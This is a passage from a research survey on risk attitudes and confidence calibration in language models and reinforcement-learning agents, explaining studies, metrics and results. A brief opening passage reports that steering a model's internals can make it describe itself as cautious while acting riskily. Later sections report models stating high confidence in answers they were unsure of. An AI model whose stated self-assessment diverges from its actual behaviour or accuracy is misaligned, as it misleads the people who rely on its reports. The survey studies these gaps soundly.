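The table shows the median effect of directions from four sources, as a multiple of the typical variation among random directions. The team counted an effect as real if it was more than 3.5 times that variation.

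| Source of the direction | Effect on choices | Effect on self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the task | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk), 6.9 (personality) |
| The model's own bold and cautious choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a bold or cautious person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles that never mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Making a model describe itself as a risk-taker barely changed its choices, and making it choose more boldly barely changed how it described itself. Directions taken from a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other, which is hard to reconcile with a general attitude to risk.

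Only the task instructions moved both, but an instruction such as "Flip as many cards as possible" also pushes a model towards large numbers. When the team removed the parts of the direction linked to quantities, task wording and answer format, it kept only 32% of its effect on choices, compared with 74% for the directions taken from the model's own choices.

The team also combined a direction that changed choices with one that changed self-description. When both parts pointed towards risk or both towards caution, words and actions moved as intended in 91% of cases. With one part reversed, the models described themselves as more cautious while taking more risk, or the other way round, in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. All four models were small, and each game required a single number rather than a series of decisions. The experiment shows that someone with access to a model's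 internals can make its words and actions disagree, but not how far they differ in ordinary use. The weak correlations on the card task are better evidence of that.

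## Risk and ambiguity in reinforcement-learning agents

A language model's choices under risk come from training that outside researchers can rarely see or repeat, so it is hard to tell what caused those choices. Reinforcement-learning agents are much simpler. Researchers can train one from scratch using only slot-machine or urn tasks, then change one feature of the training and see whether the agent's attitude to risk changes.

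### Agents that match an ideal learner

Meta-trained agents, which use their memory to learn a new task while their weights stay fixed, start with no attitude to risk. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained small networks on ten kinds of prediction task and four kinds of bandit task with two machines. They could calculate the best possible strategy for each task, which is that of a Bayesian learner that knows how the tasks are generated and maximises its expected reward.

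On the prediction tasks, the researchers gave the agent and the ideal learner the same observations and measured how far their predictions differed. For bandits, they compared total rewards instead, because two optimal players can make different choices, such as which machine to try first. After training, the agents were almost indistinguishable from the ideal learner on both measures.

Two players can earn equal rewards while deciding differently, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agent's internal states with the ideal learner's. With two machines that either pay or don't, the ideal learner only has to track four numbers, the wins and losses on each machine, while the agent's memory holds hundreds. The researchers trained another network to translate the agent's memory into the ideal learner's tally at the same point in the game, then checked whether the translation was accurate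 and whether a player acting on it would earn the same reward. They also did this in reverse. If both translations work, each system can simulate the other, and the two are in effect carrying out the same computation.

Translating from the agent to the ideal learner worked well, but the reverse sometimes failed, apparently because the agents had kept details that an ideal learner would discard. For example, a win followed by a loss gives the same tally as a loss followed by a win, but the agent may store the two sequences differently, and the tally doesn't show which one it saw. On the bandit tasks, even untrained networks passed the first check fairly well, probably because a large random network gives almost every history its own state. The second check, on rewards, is therefore more informative.

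Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, also trained agents to predict their next observation and reward. This brought the agents' internal states closer to the ideal learner's, even on tasks that ordinary meta-trained agents already played optimally. It also improved play on tasks where the agents had to seek out information.

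One of these tasks has ten ordinary machines, one that pays 5 and nine that pay 1. An eleventh machine never pays more than 1, but the amount it pays shows which machine pays 5. In a five-play version, a player who starts with the eleventh machine earns 20.55 on average, while one who tries the ordinary machines one by one earns 11. Kuo and colleagues found that ordinary meta-trained agents struggled with this task. Wang and colleagues' agent had succeeded at the five-play version in 2016, but it received a separate input for each possible payoff, which made the clue easier to use. Meta-training therefore doesn't always produce an ideal learner, even when the agent has all the information it needs.

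An agent that reaches the ideal is neutral to risk. On the last play of a game, when new information is useless, it is indifferent between a sure 0 and a coin toss for 1 or −1. It is also neutral to ambiguity, meaning it treats unknown odds like known ones. If a machine's payout rate is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, the agent values one final play on it the same as one on a machine known to pay 50% of the time. Earlier in the game it may prefer the unknown machine, but only because it can use what it learns in later plays.

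### The two-step task

Meta-training can also produce an agent that seems to plan, even when the training algorithm does no planning. The standard test is the two-step task, which CogBench presents as a choice of spaceship and then of alien. In the version used by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), action A leads to state 1 on 80% of trials and to state 2 on the other 20%, and the probabilities are reversed for action B. Each state gives a reward with a probability that changes from time to time.

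The most informative trials are those in which the player picks A, lands in state 2 by chance and gets a reward. A "model-free" learner repeats whatever was rewarded, so it will pick A again. A "model-based" learner uses a map of where each action leads, so it will switch to B, which usually leads to state 2.

Wang and colleagues trained their agents with a model-free algorithm and then froze the weights. The agents still chose in a model-based way, as people and rats usually do. The researchers suggest that the brain may work similarly, with simple reward learning driven by dopamine training the prefrontal cortex to use a task's structure.

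A player could also produce this switch without looking ahead on each trial, by keeping track of which state is currently better and remembering which first action goes with it. In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Ji-An and Mattar (2022) found that this account matched their networks' choice probabilities and that look-ahead planning did not. The match improved with more training. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) still lists evaluating actions with an internal map of the transitions as one of the task's requirements. But if Ji-An and Mattar are right, switching after a lucky trial does not by itself show that a player is planning, because the simpler tracking process also predicts it.

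### Risk aversion that nobody specified

A learning algorithm can also end up avoiding risk without being designed to. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, proved this for epsilon-greedy, a common method. In each round, the algorithm picks an option at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise picks the option with the best average reward so far.

Suppose one option always pays 0 and the other pays 1 or −1 with equal probability, so both average 0. Let ε, the chance that the algorithm picks at random, be 10%. If the first try of the risky option pays −1, its average is below 0 and the algorithm picks it only by chance, in 5% of rounds, so it takes 20 rounds on average to try it again. If the first try pays 1 instead, the algorithm picks the risky option in 95% of rounds, and the option's average soon falls toward 0. The algorithm therefore corrects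 overestimates of the risky option much faster than underestimates.

The effect is large. If the algorithm tries the risky option 100 times while that option's average is above 0 and 100 times while it is below, the first 100 tries take about 105 rounds and the second 100 take about 2,000. The algorithm therefore chooses the risky option in fewer than 10% of rounds, although neither option is better.

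Haupt and Narayanan's theorem covers the case where ε shrinks over time. It has three conditions:

- The probability ε falls to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite. For example, 1/t in round t is slow enough, but 1/t² is not.
- One option always pays the same amount, and no other option pays more on average.
- The payoffs of every other option vary continuously and symmetrically around their average.

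Under these conditions, the probability that the algorithm chooses the sure option approaches 1. The result also holds for payoffs of 1 and −1, as in the example. As ε shrinks, the algorithm takes longer to return to an option that has given poor results, so it chooses the sure option almost all the time.

In simulations, the algorithm also avoided risk when payoffs were not symmetric. When no option was completely safe, it still chose the less variable ones more often, but not always. If the risky option has a higher average payoff, epsilon-greedy eventually learns this, but in the simulations it could avoid the better option for a long time first. Haupt and Narayanan worry that lenders using such algorithms could turn down applicants from groups with more variable credit records, even when those applicants are just as likely to repay.

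They propose two ways to make the algorithm risk-neutral. The first gives more weight to payoffs from options the algorithm was unlikely to choose, dividing each payoff by the square root of the probability of choosing that option. This works for two options if the algorithm explores enough, but it failed in a simulation with three. Dividing by the probability itself gives unbiased estimates, but it made the algorithm seek risk. The second adds a bonus for rarely tried options, as upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms do. A large enough bonus restores risk neutrality for any number of options.

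### Setting an agent's attitude to risk

Researchers can also build in a risk attitude by changing how an agent learns from surprises. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, modified the usual learning equation to

new V = old V + 2α × s × d, where d = reward − old V and s = 1/(1 + exp(−κd)).

The researchers choose κ, the risk setting. When κ is 0, s is always ½ and the equation reduces to the ordinary one. When κ is −1, a payoff that is 1 point worse than expected changes the estimate 2.7 times as much as one that is 1 point better, so options with variable payoffs end up with low estimates. If payoffs follow a bell curve, the estimate settles at the average plus κ/2 times the variance.

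Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, showed that applying a suitable curve to an agent's prediction errors can reproduce features of prospect theory. The agent behaves as if it overestimated small probabilities and underestimated large ones, although it is never given any probabilities and has no equation for distorting them.

Delétang and colleagues tested their method in a small grid world, where agents had to collect a reward near water while a strong wind pushed them around. More risk-averse agents spent less time in the water. The risk-neutral agent earned the most on average, and the most risk-averse one sometimes failed to reach the reward.

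An aversion to variability can also lead to bad choices. In a similar grid world in *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), highly risk-averse agents ran straight into an obstacle because hitting it ended the game with a sure loss of 35 points. Moderately risk-averse agents still took the dangerous narrow route to the goal.

In their last experiment, Delétang and colleagues meta-trained five agents with risk settings of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Each game had 20 rounds and two machines, one with a fixed reward and the other with rewards that varied around an average with a variance of 0.5. For a single choice, the formula implies that an agent with a setting of −1 should give up 0.25 points on average to avoid the variation. By the last round, agents with lower settings mostly needed a higher average before they chose the risky machine.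 The two risk-averse agents also chose inconsistently in many games, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

The neutral agent was slightly risk-averse. Delétang and colleagues think this came from the random exploration during its training, but they did not test this. Biased sampling within each game could have the same effect. Even an ideal risk-neutral player will drop the risky machine after enough bad luck, and it won't go back because it learns nothing more about that machine while playing the fixed one. When the two machines are equally good, such a player will end on the fixed one more than half the time. An experimenter who looks only at the last round could mistake this for risk aversion.

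### Rigging the training world

Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, changed the agent's experience instead of its learning equation. During training, they made good or bad outcomes more likely than they should have been, depending on how the agent itself valued them. If an outcome o normally has probability T(o) and the agent values it at V(o), its new probability is proportional to

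T(o) × exp(κV(o)).

Suppose an urn holds five green marbles worth 1 and five red ones worth −1. With κ at −1, the formula raises the chance of drawing red from 50% to 88%, so the urn's average payoff falls from 0 to −0.76. An urn of white marbles, worth 0 each, is unaffected. An agent trained in this world learns to avoid mixed urns, and the effect is strongest where the payoffs vary most.

The researchers then tested the agents with fair draws, having them choose between a white urn and each of the 66 possible mixtures of ten red, green and white marbles. Agents with a setting of −1 mostly took the white urn, and those with higher settings took more risks. The same was true when the agents could not see the contents and had to learn about them over 20 draws.

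These agents could be described as risk-averse or as wrong about the odds. In the rigged world, avoiding a mixed urn gives the highest expected reward, and the agent keeps avoiding it when the draws become fair. Someone who saw only its choices couldn't tell whether it dislikes variation or expects bad outcomes more often than the urn's contents suggest. The researchers can tell only because they designed the training.

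### Ellsberg's two urns

A gamble involves risk when the player knows the probabilities and ambiguity when the player doesn't. The economist Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people treat the two differently. In the usual version of his example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people choose the first urn when offered a prize for drawing red, and choose it again when the same prize is for drawing black.

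No single estimate of the unknown urn's mixture can justify preferring the known urn for bets on both red and black. Someone who prefers the known urn for red should think that fewer than half of the balls in the unknown urn are red. But then more than half must be black, so the unknown urn is the better bet for black. Grau-Moya and colleagues use this argument to show that an agent with one fixed set of beliefs can't be ambiguity-averse, however pessimistic those beliefs are.

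An agent can make both choices if it considers several possible mixtures and judges each bet by the worst mixture for that bet. Suppose it thinks that anywhere from 30% to 70% of the balls in the unknown urn could be red. If the prize is 100, a bet on either colour is worth 50 with the known urn, but only 30 in the worst case with the unknown urn. As the agent sees more balls from the unknown urn, the range narrows and the ambiguity turns into ordinary risk. Economists disagree about whether such caution is irrational or a sensible response to having no basis for an estimate.

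The difference matters for safety because a risk-averse agent may not notice a danger it has rarely observed. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) gives the example of a simulated car that can take a long, safe route or a shortcut across three hazardous squares. The shortcut is better on average but ends in a crash on about 27% of drives. If the three squares are equally dangerous, each has a crash risk of about 10%. An agent with only five records of a square would then have a 59% chance of seeing no crash there, in which case its best single estimate of the risk would be zero.

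Two of the agents in the experiment followed the same risk-averse rule, which judges a route by its worst outcomes. The agent that used single estimates of crash probabilities was unsafe while it had few observations of the hazards, whereas the agent that used a range of plausible probabilities took the safe route throughout.

### Training a response to the unknown

To make an agent respond to ambiguity, Grau-Moya and colleagues first gave it a way to detect unfamiliar situations. They trained 20 networks separately on urns of red, green and white marbles. The networks learned similar values for these marbles, but their values for colours absent from training differed, and the differences grew with the number of unfamiliar marbles.

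Another agent then learned to choose between urns. In the main experiments, its only inputs were the average and spread of the 20 networks' estimates. Its training included blue marbles, which were new to the 20 networks, and the researchers set the value of a blue marble at −1, 0, 1 or 2. Finally, they tested it with yellow marbles, which were new to both the agent and the networks. Agents avoided urns with yellow marbles if blue marbles had been bad in training, and preferred those urns if blue marbles had been good.

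The result also held in a grid world, where agents walked around picking up marbles. If unfamiliar marbles had been good in training, the agents picked up more of a new grey kind. If unfamiliar marbles had been bad, they picked up fewer, and missed some of the valuable green ones while avoiding the grey.

These agents respond to novelty, but that is only part of what Ellsberg described. His players know what each colour is worth but not how many balls there are of each, while the agents knew how many yellow marbles there were but not what they were worth. Grau-Moya and colleagues argue that the reasoning is the same in both cases, but they did not test whether an agent would still choose the known urn after the winning colour changed. A single set of beliefs about the urns could not explain preferring the known urn both times.

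### Testing causes by changing the training

Controlling an agent's whole history can help researchers isolate the cause of its behaviour. The agents had the same design and training method and differed only in what blue marbles had been worth, so that difference must have caused their different reactions to yellow marbles. The researchers also trained five agents for each condition of the urn experiments, so one unusual training run is unlikely to explain the result.

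Wang and colleagues had applied the same approach to learning strategies in 2016. They trained some agents on pairs of machines whose payout rates always added up to 100%, and others on pairs with unrelated rates. The first group did better than the second when the rates were linked, because they could learn about both machines from each result, but worse when the rates were unrelated. They were relying on a habit that had worked throughout their training, though an experimenter who saw only their choices might have called it a flaw in their reasoning.

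Researchers can rarely do this with language models. Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3 showed some of the biases described by Kahneman and Tversky, but they could not retrain it without the books and articles about those biases. A few studies come closer. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model only on arithmetic, with different ranges of numbers, though the model itself made no choices. Ge and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 3 from successive stages of training, but those stages differed in many ways at once.

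## How well confidence tracks correctness

A player deciding whether to keep exploring or how much to bet needs some idea of how likely it is to be right. In the experiments so far, researchers mostly inferred that estimate from the player's choices. They can also ask for a confidence rating with each answer and compare the ratings with the accuracy of the answers.

### Calibration and sensitivity

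Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right. One gives its confidence as 60% every time. The other gives 95% when it is right and 85% when it is wrong. The first model's confidence matches its overall accuracy. The second model is overconfident, but only its ratings can be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. The constant model is perfectly calibrated, so its error is zero. The overconfident model is badly calibrated because every answer it gives with 85% confidence is wrong. It has a gap of 5 points on 60% of its answers and 85 points on the other 40%,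 so its error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 85 = 37 points.

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The constant model's ratings don't help find its 40 mistakes, but someone who knew that the overconfident model rates its wrong answers 85% could find all of them. Researchers often measure sensitivity by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The constant model has an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the overconfident model has a perfect AUC of 1.

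Bad calibration is also easier to fix. A user could read the overconfident model's 95% as 100% and its 85% as 0%, but no conversion would make a constant rating informative.

### Stated confidence and answer probabilities

Researchers usually ask a language model to state its confidence as a number, which works with any model. But the number is text, so the model may produce it partly because people often write such numbers.

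When researchers can see the probabilities that a model computed for its words, they can use those instead. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, averaged their logarithms:

confidence = (1/L) × Σ log p(token), summed over the answer's L tokens.

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the average log-probability is −0.51, equivalent to a probability of 0.6 per token. Cacioli calls this a measure of fluency, because it depends on wording as well as knowledge. A model that consistently gives the same fact but can phrase it in several ways may assign each phrasing a low probability.

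Kadavath and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2022 by asking a model whether its own answer was true and measuring the probability it gave to the word "True". *Not One Belief* (2026) compared this measure with stated confidence in conversations. The probability of "True" was good at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, and it changed mainly when the other speaker contradicted the model. Stated confidence changed mostly in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and it changed with the length of the conversation rather than with the evidence.

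A model's stated confidence can differ from other signs of its uncertainty. In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

### An early test with slot machines

CogBench included one of the first psychological tests of language models' confidence. In early 2024, Coda-Forno and colleagues had models choose repeatedly between two slot machines, one paying about 60 dollars on average and the other about 40. The machines swapped average payouts every 18 to 22 rounds. After each choice, the model rated from 0 to 1 how confident it was that it had picked the better machine.

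Most of the seven best-known models did poorly on the task, but GPT-4 and Claude 1 chose about as well as people. The models that chose well also scored higher on metacognition, though lower than people. Across all 35 models, those trained on human feedback tended to score higher.

The link between choosing well and judging one's own choices may come partly from the scoring. For each round, the score is

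1 − (correct − scaled confidence)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and the scaling turns a model's lowest rating into 0 and its highest into 1. Suppose two players nearly always give their highest rating, whether they are right or wrong. A player who picks the better machine 90% of the time scores about 0.9, and one who picks it 60% of the time scores about 0.6, although neither player's confidence separates anything.

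The comparison with people is also rough. People played 400 rounds and used a rating scale with fixed steps, while the models played about 80 rounds and gave decimals.

### Signal detection theory

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate confidence from ability. Suppose a player reads sentences, half of which have had the word "the" removed, and must say which ones are incomplete. The theory assumes that each sentence gives the player some evidence, which we can picture as how odd the sentence seems. The oddness of intact sentences follows a bell curve, and the oddness of incomplete ones follows a second bell curve with a higher average. The player answers "removed" whenever the oddness passes a threshold, called the criterion.

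The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d prime"). It measures how well the player can tell the sentences apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of incomplete sentences that the player calls incomplete, and the false-alarm rate is the share of intact sentences that it calls incomplete. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. A player with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of 2. A more cautious player might have rates of 69% and 7%, which also give a d′ of about 2 because only the player's criterion is different.

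A player can use the same evidence to rate its confidence. An ideal player gives a high rating when the oddness is far from the criterion and a low rating when it is close. Even these ratings separate right answers from wrong ones only as well as the evidence allows. For an ideal player with no bias towards either answer, the AUC is about 0.66 when d′ is 1, 0.80 when d′ is 2 and 0.90 when d′ is 3. Two models can therefore have different AUCs just because the task is easier for one of them.

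Psychologists allow for this with a measure called meta-d′, which is the d′ at which an ideal player would produce the observed ratings. If a player has a d′ of 2 but its ratings give an AUC of only 0.66, its meta-d′ is about 1. The ratio meta-d′/d′, often called the M-ratio, measures metacognitive efficiency, or how much of the available evidence is reflected in the ratings. In this example it is 0.5. It is 1 for an ideal player and can exceed 1 if the player gets more evidence after answering.

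The AUC, d′ and meta-d′ require progressively more assumptions. The AUC requires only that the ratings can be put in order. The usual formula for d′ applies to a choice between two answers and assumes that the evidence in the two cases follows bell curves of equal width. Meta-d′ also assumes that confidence draws on the same evidence as the answer.

### Monitoring and regulation in three models

Three studies that first appeared in March 2026 applied these ideas to language models. The missing-"the" task comes from *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), which tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp without its thinking mode, and Mistral Medium. The models also judged whether sentences were positive or negative and whether they came from speech or writing. Each model answered at least 10,000 items per task and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

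The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models' ratings carried much of the available information but never all of it. GPT-5 was about equally efficient across tasks, but its AUC varied between them, rising and falling with d′. Across all models and tasks, the correlation between AUC and d′ was 0.9.

DeepSeek's ratings for positive and negative sentences had a higher AUC than Mistral's for speech and writing, but a lower M-ratio. DeepSeek had the easier task and used less of the evidence it had. AUC is still the more useful measure for deciding which answers to check, because it describes how well the ratings identify mistakes. The M-ratio is more useful for comparing how well the models judge themselves.

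Servajean and Servajean also tested whether a model changes its decisions to suit the risks (regulation). In some runs, they warned the model in the prompt that wrongly giving one of the two answers carried a high risk. GPT-5 shifted its criterion away from the risky answer in every task, ending more than 0.6 from neutral. For a model with a d′ of 2, moving the criterion from neutral to 0.6 would cut the risky answer from 50% of responses to about 36%. The other two models usually shifted in the same direction, though some of their shifts were small or uncertain.

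The results suggest that the models made this shift mostly by giving up the risky answers they were least sure of. Giving up risky answers at random could also produce the shift, but it would lower d′, which measures how well a model tells the sentences apart. If a model with a d′ of 2 dropped half of its "removed" answers at random, its d′ would fall to about 1.2. The researchers found no clear change in d′ in 23 of 27 comparisons. GPT-5's results for the missing "the" are less clear, because its d′ differed by around 40% between some of the prompts.

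### Questions without two fixed answers

Most questions people ask a language model have more than two possible answers. For a quiz question such as "Who painted this?", there is no pair of bell curves, so d′ has no obvious meaning. Some researchers substitute "right" and "wrong" for the two kinds of sentence and calculate d′ from the confidence ratings. Both d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of ratings and results, which forces their ratio close to 1 however good the ratings are. Cacioli used this method in an early version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* but later rejected it.

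The current version, from July 2026, replaces the ratio with the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

share = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct).

I is mutual information and H is entropy, the measures used earlier for exploration. The share is 0 for the constant model and 1 for the overconfident one. Calculating it doesn't require normal distributions or a choice between only two options.

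Cacioli tested four small open models on 5,000 questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Each model answered every question at seven sampling temperatures, giving 224,000 answers. The table shows the results at temperature 1, with answer probabilities as the measure of confidence.

| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | AUC, TriviaQA | Share, TriviaQA | Share, Natural Questions |
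|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base version | 48% | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 58% | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 63% | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The most accurate model on TriviaQA had the least informative confidence, but accuracy and informativeness were unrelated on Natural Questions. Cacioli writes that Gemma 2 came last on both sets, although Mistral scored lower on Natural Questions in the paper's figures. Raising the temperature made all four models less accurate, but for three of them it barely changed how informative their confidence was.

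Earlier versions reported that more accurate models always had less informative confidence. That finding came largely from a marking error. The program that checked the answers often rejected a correct name when it appeared inside a longer sentence, so it missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After the correction, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points and its confidence dropped from most informative of the four models to third. The marking is still imperfect, so small differences in the table may not be real.

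### The scale on offer

A model's stated confidence also depends on which numbers it may choose from. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects), GSM8K (school maths problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

On the usual confidence scale of 0 to 100, three numbers made up at least 78% of each model's ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, and it was right on 85% of the questions it rated that way. When the scale ran from 3 to 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's ratings fell outside the permitted range.

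Dai and Wang recommend a scale of 0 to 20 instead. It raised the M-ratio of every model, for example from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. Reasonable alternatives such as 0 to 50 made little difference, while a scale of 60 to 100 lowered GPT-5.2's ratio to 0.69.

Two problems weaken the evidence for the 0–20 scale. Dai and Wang calculated d′ from the confidence ratings, so Cacioli's objection applies to their ratios. They also counted a rating as high if it was above a fixed fraction of the scale, such as 90%. On a scale of 0 to 5, only 5 counts as high, while on a scale of 0 to 20, both 19 and 20 do. Changing the scale therefore changes what counts as high confidence, even if the model's judgement stays the same.

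The improvement in calibration has a similar problem, because its size depends on how the answers are binned. GPT-5.2's calibration error on MMLU fell from 8.2 points to 5.4 with the new scale when the bins were equally wide, but only from 5.1 to 4.8 when each bin held the same number of answers. The models' accuracy on GSM8K is also puzzling. GPT-5.2 solved 78% of the problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro 75%, although much older models could solve nearly all of them, so there may have been a fault in the prompts or the marking.

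These problems also affect attempts to compare stated confidence with answer probabilities. Liu, Gani and colleagues' July 2026 survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, contrasts M-ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05 from answer probabilities with Dai and Wang's 0.62 to 0.92 from stated confidence. The two sets of figures come from different models, and at least the second set doesn't measure efficiency in the usual sense, so comparing them can't show which kind of confidence is more informative.

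### Thirty-three models on one test

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), the largest comparison, used the AUC to measure how well models' stated confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. It tested 33 models in March and April 2026 on up to 1,500 MMLU questions each. The AUC ranged from 0.50 for Gemma 3 1B, whose ratings were no better than chance, to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.77 and GPT-5.4 only 0.65. The best models got about 95% of the questions right, leaving only about 75 mistakes each, so even a few errors in the answer key would affect their AUC noticeably.

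A newer model can have a higher AUC without being any better at detecting its own mistakes. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.77, compared with 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B. It correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older model had got wrong with high confidence, but on those it still got wrong, its confidence was only 3 points lower than the older model's. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected 35% of Opus 4.1's confident mistakes. On the rest, its confidence was 8 points lower than Opus 4.1's, which is better evidence of improved self-monitoring.

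Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best on applied and professional subjects and worst on formal reasoning and natural science. The four small models had also done worst on science and technology, in a test that used different questions and a different measure of confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.89 on applied subjects and 0.49 on science, so its overall AUC of 0.71 is not a good estimate for either.

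Averages can hide calibration problems. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) had GPT-4.1 nano decide whether invented patients had Alzheimer-type decline or depression. The model was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 78%, so it seemed underconfident. But in moderate Alzheimer-type cases with conflicting evidence, it was right only 44% of the time, with a confidence of 73%. Those cases accounted for five of its seven mistakes.

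The way a model is asked about its confidence also matters. Twenty of the 33 models had also taken a test in which they chose to keep or withdraw each answer. How well those choices separated right answers from wrong ones did not predict the AUC of the models' stated confidence at all.

None of these studies tested people. Liu and colleagues cite work in which commercial models had better sensitivity than people on some tasks, such as predicting American football results, but the samples were small. In one of those studies, people adjusted their confidence after seeing how they had done on a task, but the models struggled to do so. The survey also cites evidence that long reasoning can make self-assessment worse, though only from tasks that involved manipulating digits. In Cacioli's atlas, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a higher AUC than the two other DeepSeek models.

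### Tests from autumn 2026

Tests of more recent models have not settled the question. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got very different results in three tests between September and November 2026.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the model answered questions as an agent and rated its confidence at 90 or more for nearly all its answers. On the standard version of the test, those answers averaged 98.5% confidence, and 83% were right. In a version with the evidence buried, the model rated five answers below 90, and four of them were wrong, but it gave 22 other wrong answers ratings of 90 or more. Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely.

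*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether models could identify a teenager's writing. The correlation between confidence and correctness was about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was slightly more confident when it was wrong. Confidence varied far more between models, whose averages ranged from 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 88% for Gemini, than within any one model. A rating of 85% was therefore a better indication of which model gave it than of whether the answer was correct.

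GPT-5.6 Sol did better at forecasting its own success in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had the Ultra version pick 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It gave each one a probability, then attempted the 87 that remained after the researchers checked the list. Its forecasts had an AUC of 0.71. The test was demanding because the model had already left out conjectures it thought it was unlikely to settle, and the answers to the rest were not yet known.

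### Knowing the question or knowing oneself

A model can get a high AUC without using any information about itself. If some questions are hard for every model, it can do this by giving low confidence ratings to questions that look obscure.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) tested whether a model's confidence reflects what that particular model knows, using 20 leading models and six benchmarks. If it does, then when one model is confident and another isn't, the confident one should be right more often. Once the researchers removed the questions on which all the models agreed, the link between confidence and performance collapsed. On factual questions, the models seemed to judge the same questions to be hard and to differ mainly in how hard a question had to be before they expressed doubt.

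Mathematics was an apparent exception, but when asked for their confidence there, the reasoning models tried to solve the problem first. This is a different ability from sensing in advance what they know. The difference may not matter to someone deciding whether to rely on such a model, since a correct solution is good evidence that the model can solve the problem.

The models gave only yes-or-no confidence judgements in this study, which may have hidden finer differences between them. A shared sense of difficulty can still help a user find the answers most likely to be wrong, but it helps much less in choosing which of two models to believe when they disagree.

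## Whether models act on their own uncertainty

A model can correctly judge that its answer is probably wrong and still give it. Liu and colleagues explain that psychologists distinguish monitoring from metacognitive control. Monitoring means judging how well you are doing, which is what confidence ratings measure. Control means using that judgement to decide what to do, for example whether to answer, abstain or look for more information.

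### The opt-out test

Animals can't give confidence ratings, so psychologists test control directly by letting them skip trials. Suppose a rat hears a tone and has to press one lever if it was short and another if it was long. The rat gets six food pellets for a right answer, none for a wrong one, and four for pressing a third lever that skips the trial. If its probability of being right is p, answering gets it 6p pellets on average, so it should skip whenever p is below two-thirds. If it mostly skips medium-length tones, which are the hardest to classify, it seems to know when it is unsure.

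A long-standing objection is that the rat may not be using its confidence to decide. Answering after medium tones has brought few rewards, so the rat may have learned to press the third lever when it hears one, just as it learned to press the first lever after a short tone. A better test compares the rat's choices across repeated trials with the same tone. If the rat skips that tone more often on trials when it would have answered wrongly, the tone alone can't explain the difference.

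A language model could also skip questions because they look obscure, without using any information about itself, just as it can give such questions low confidence ratings. An experimenter has to show that the model's own uncertainty affects its choices even among questions that look equally difficult.

### Delegating questions and changing answers

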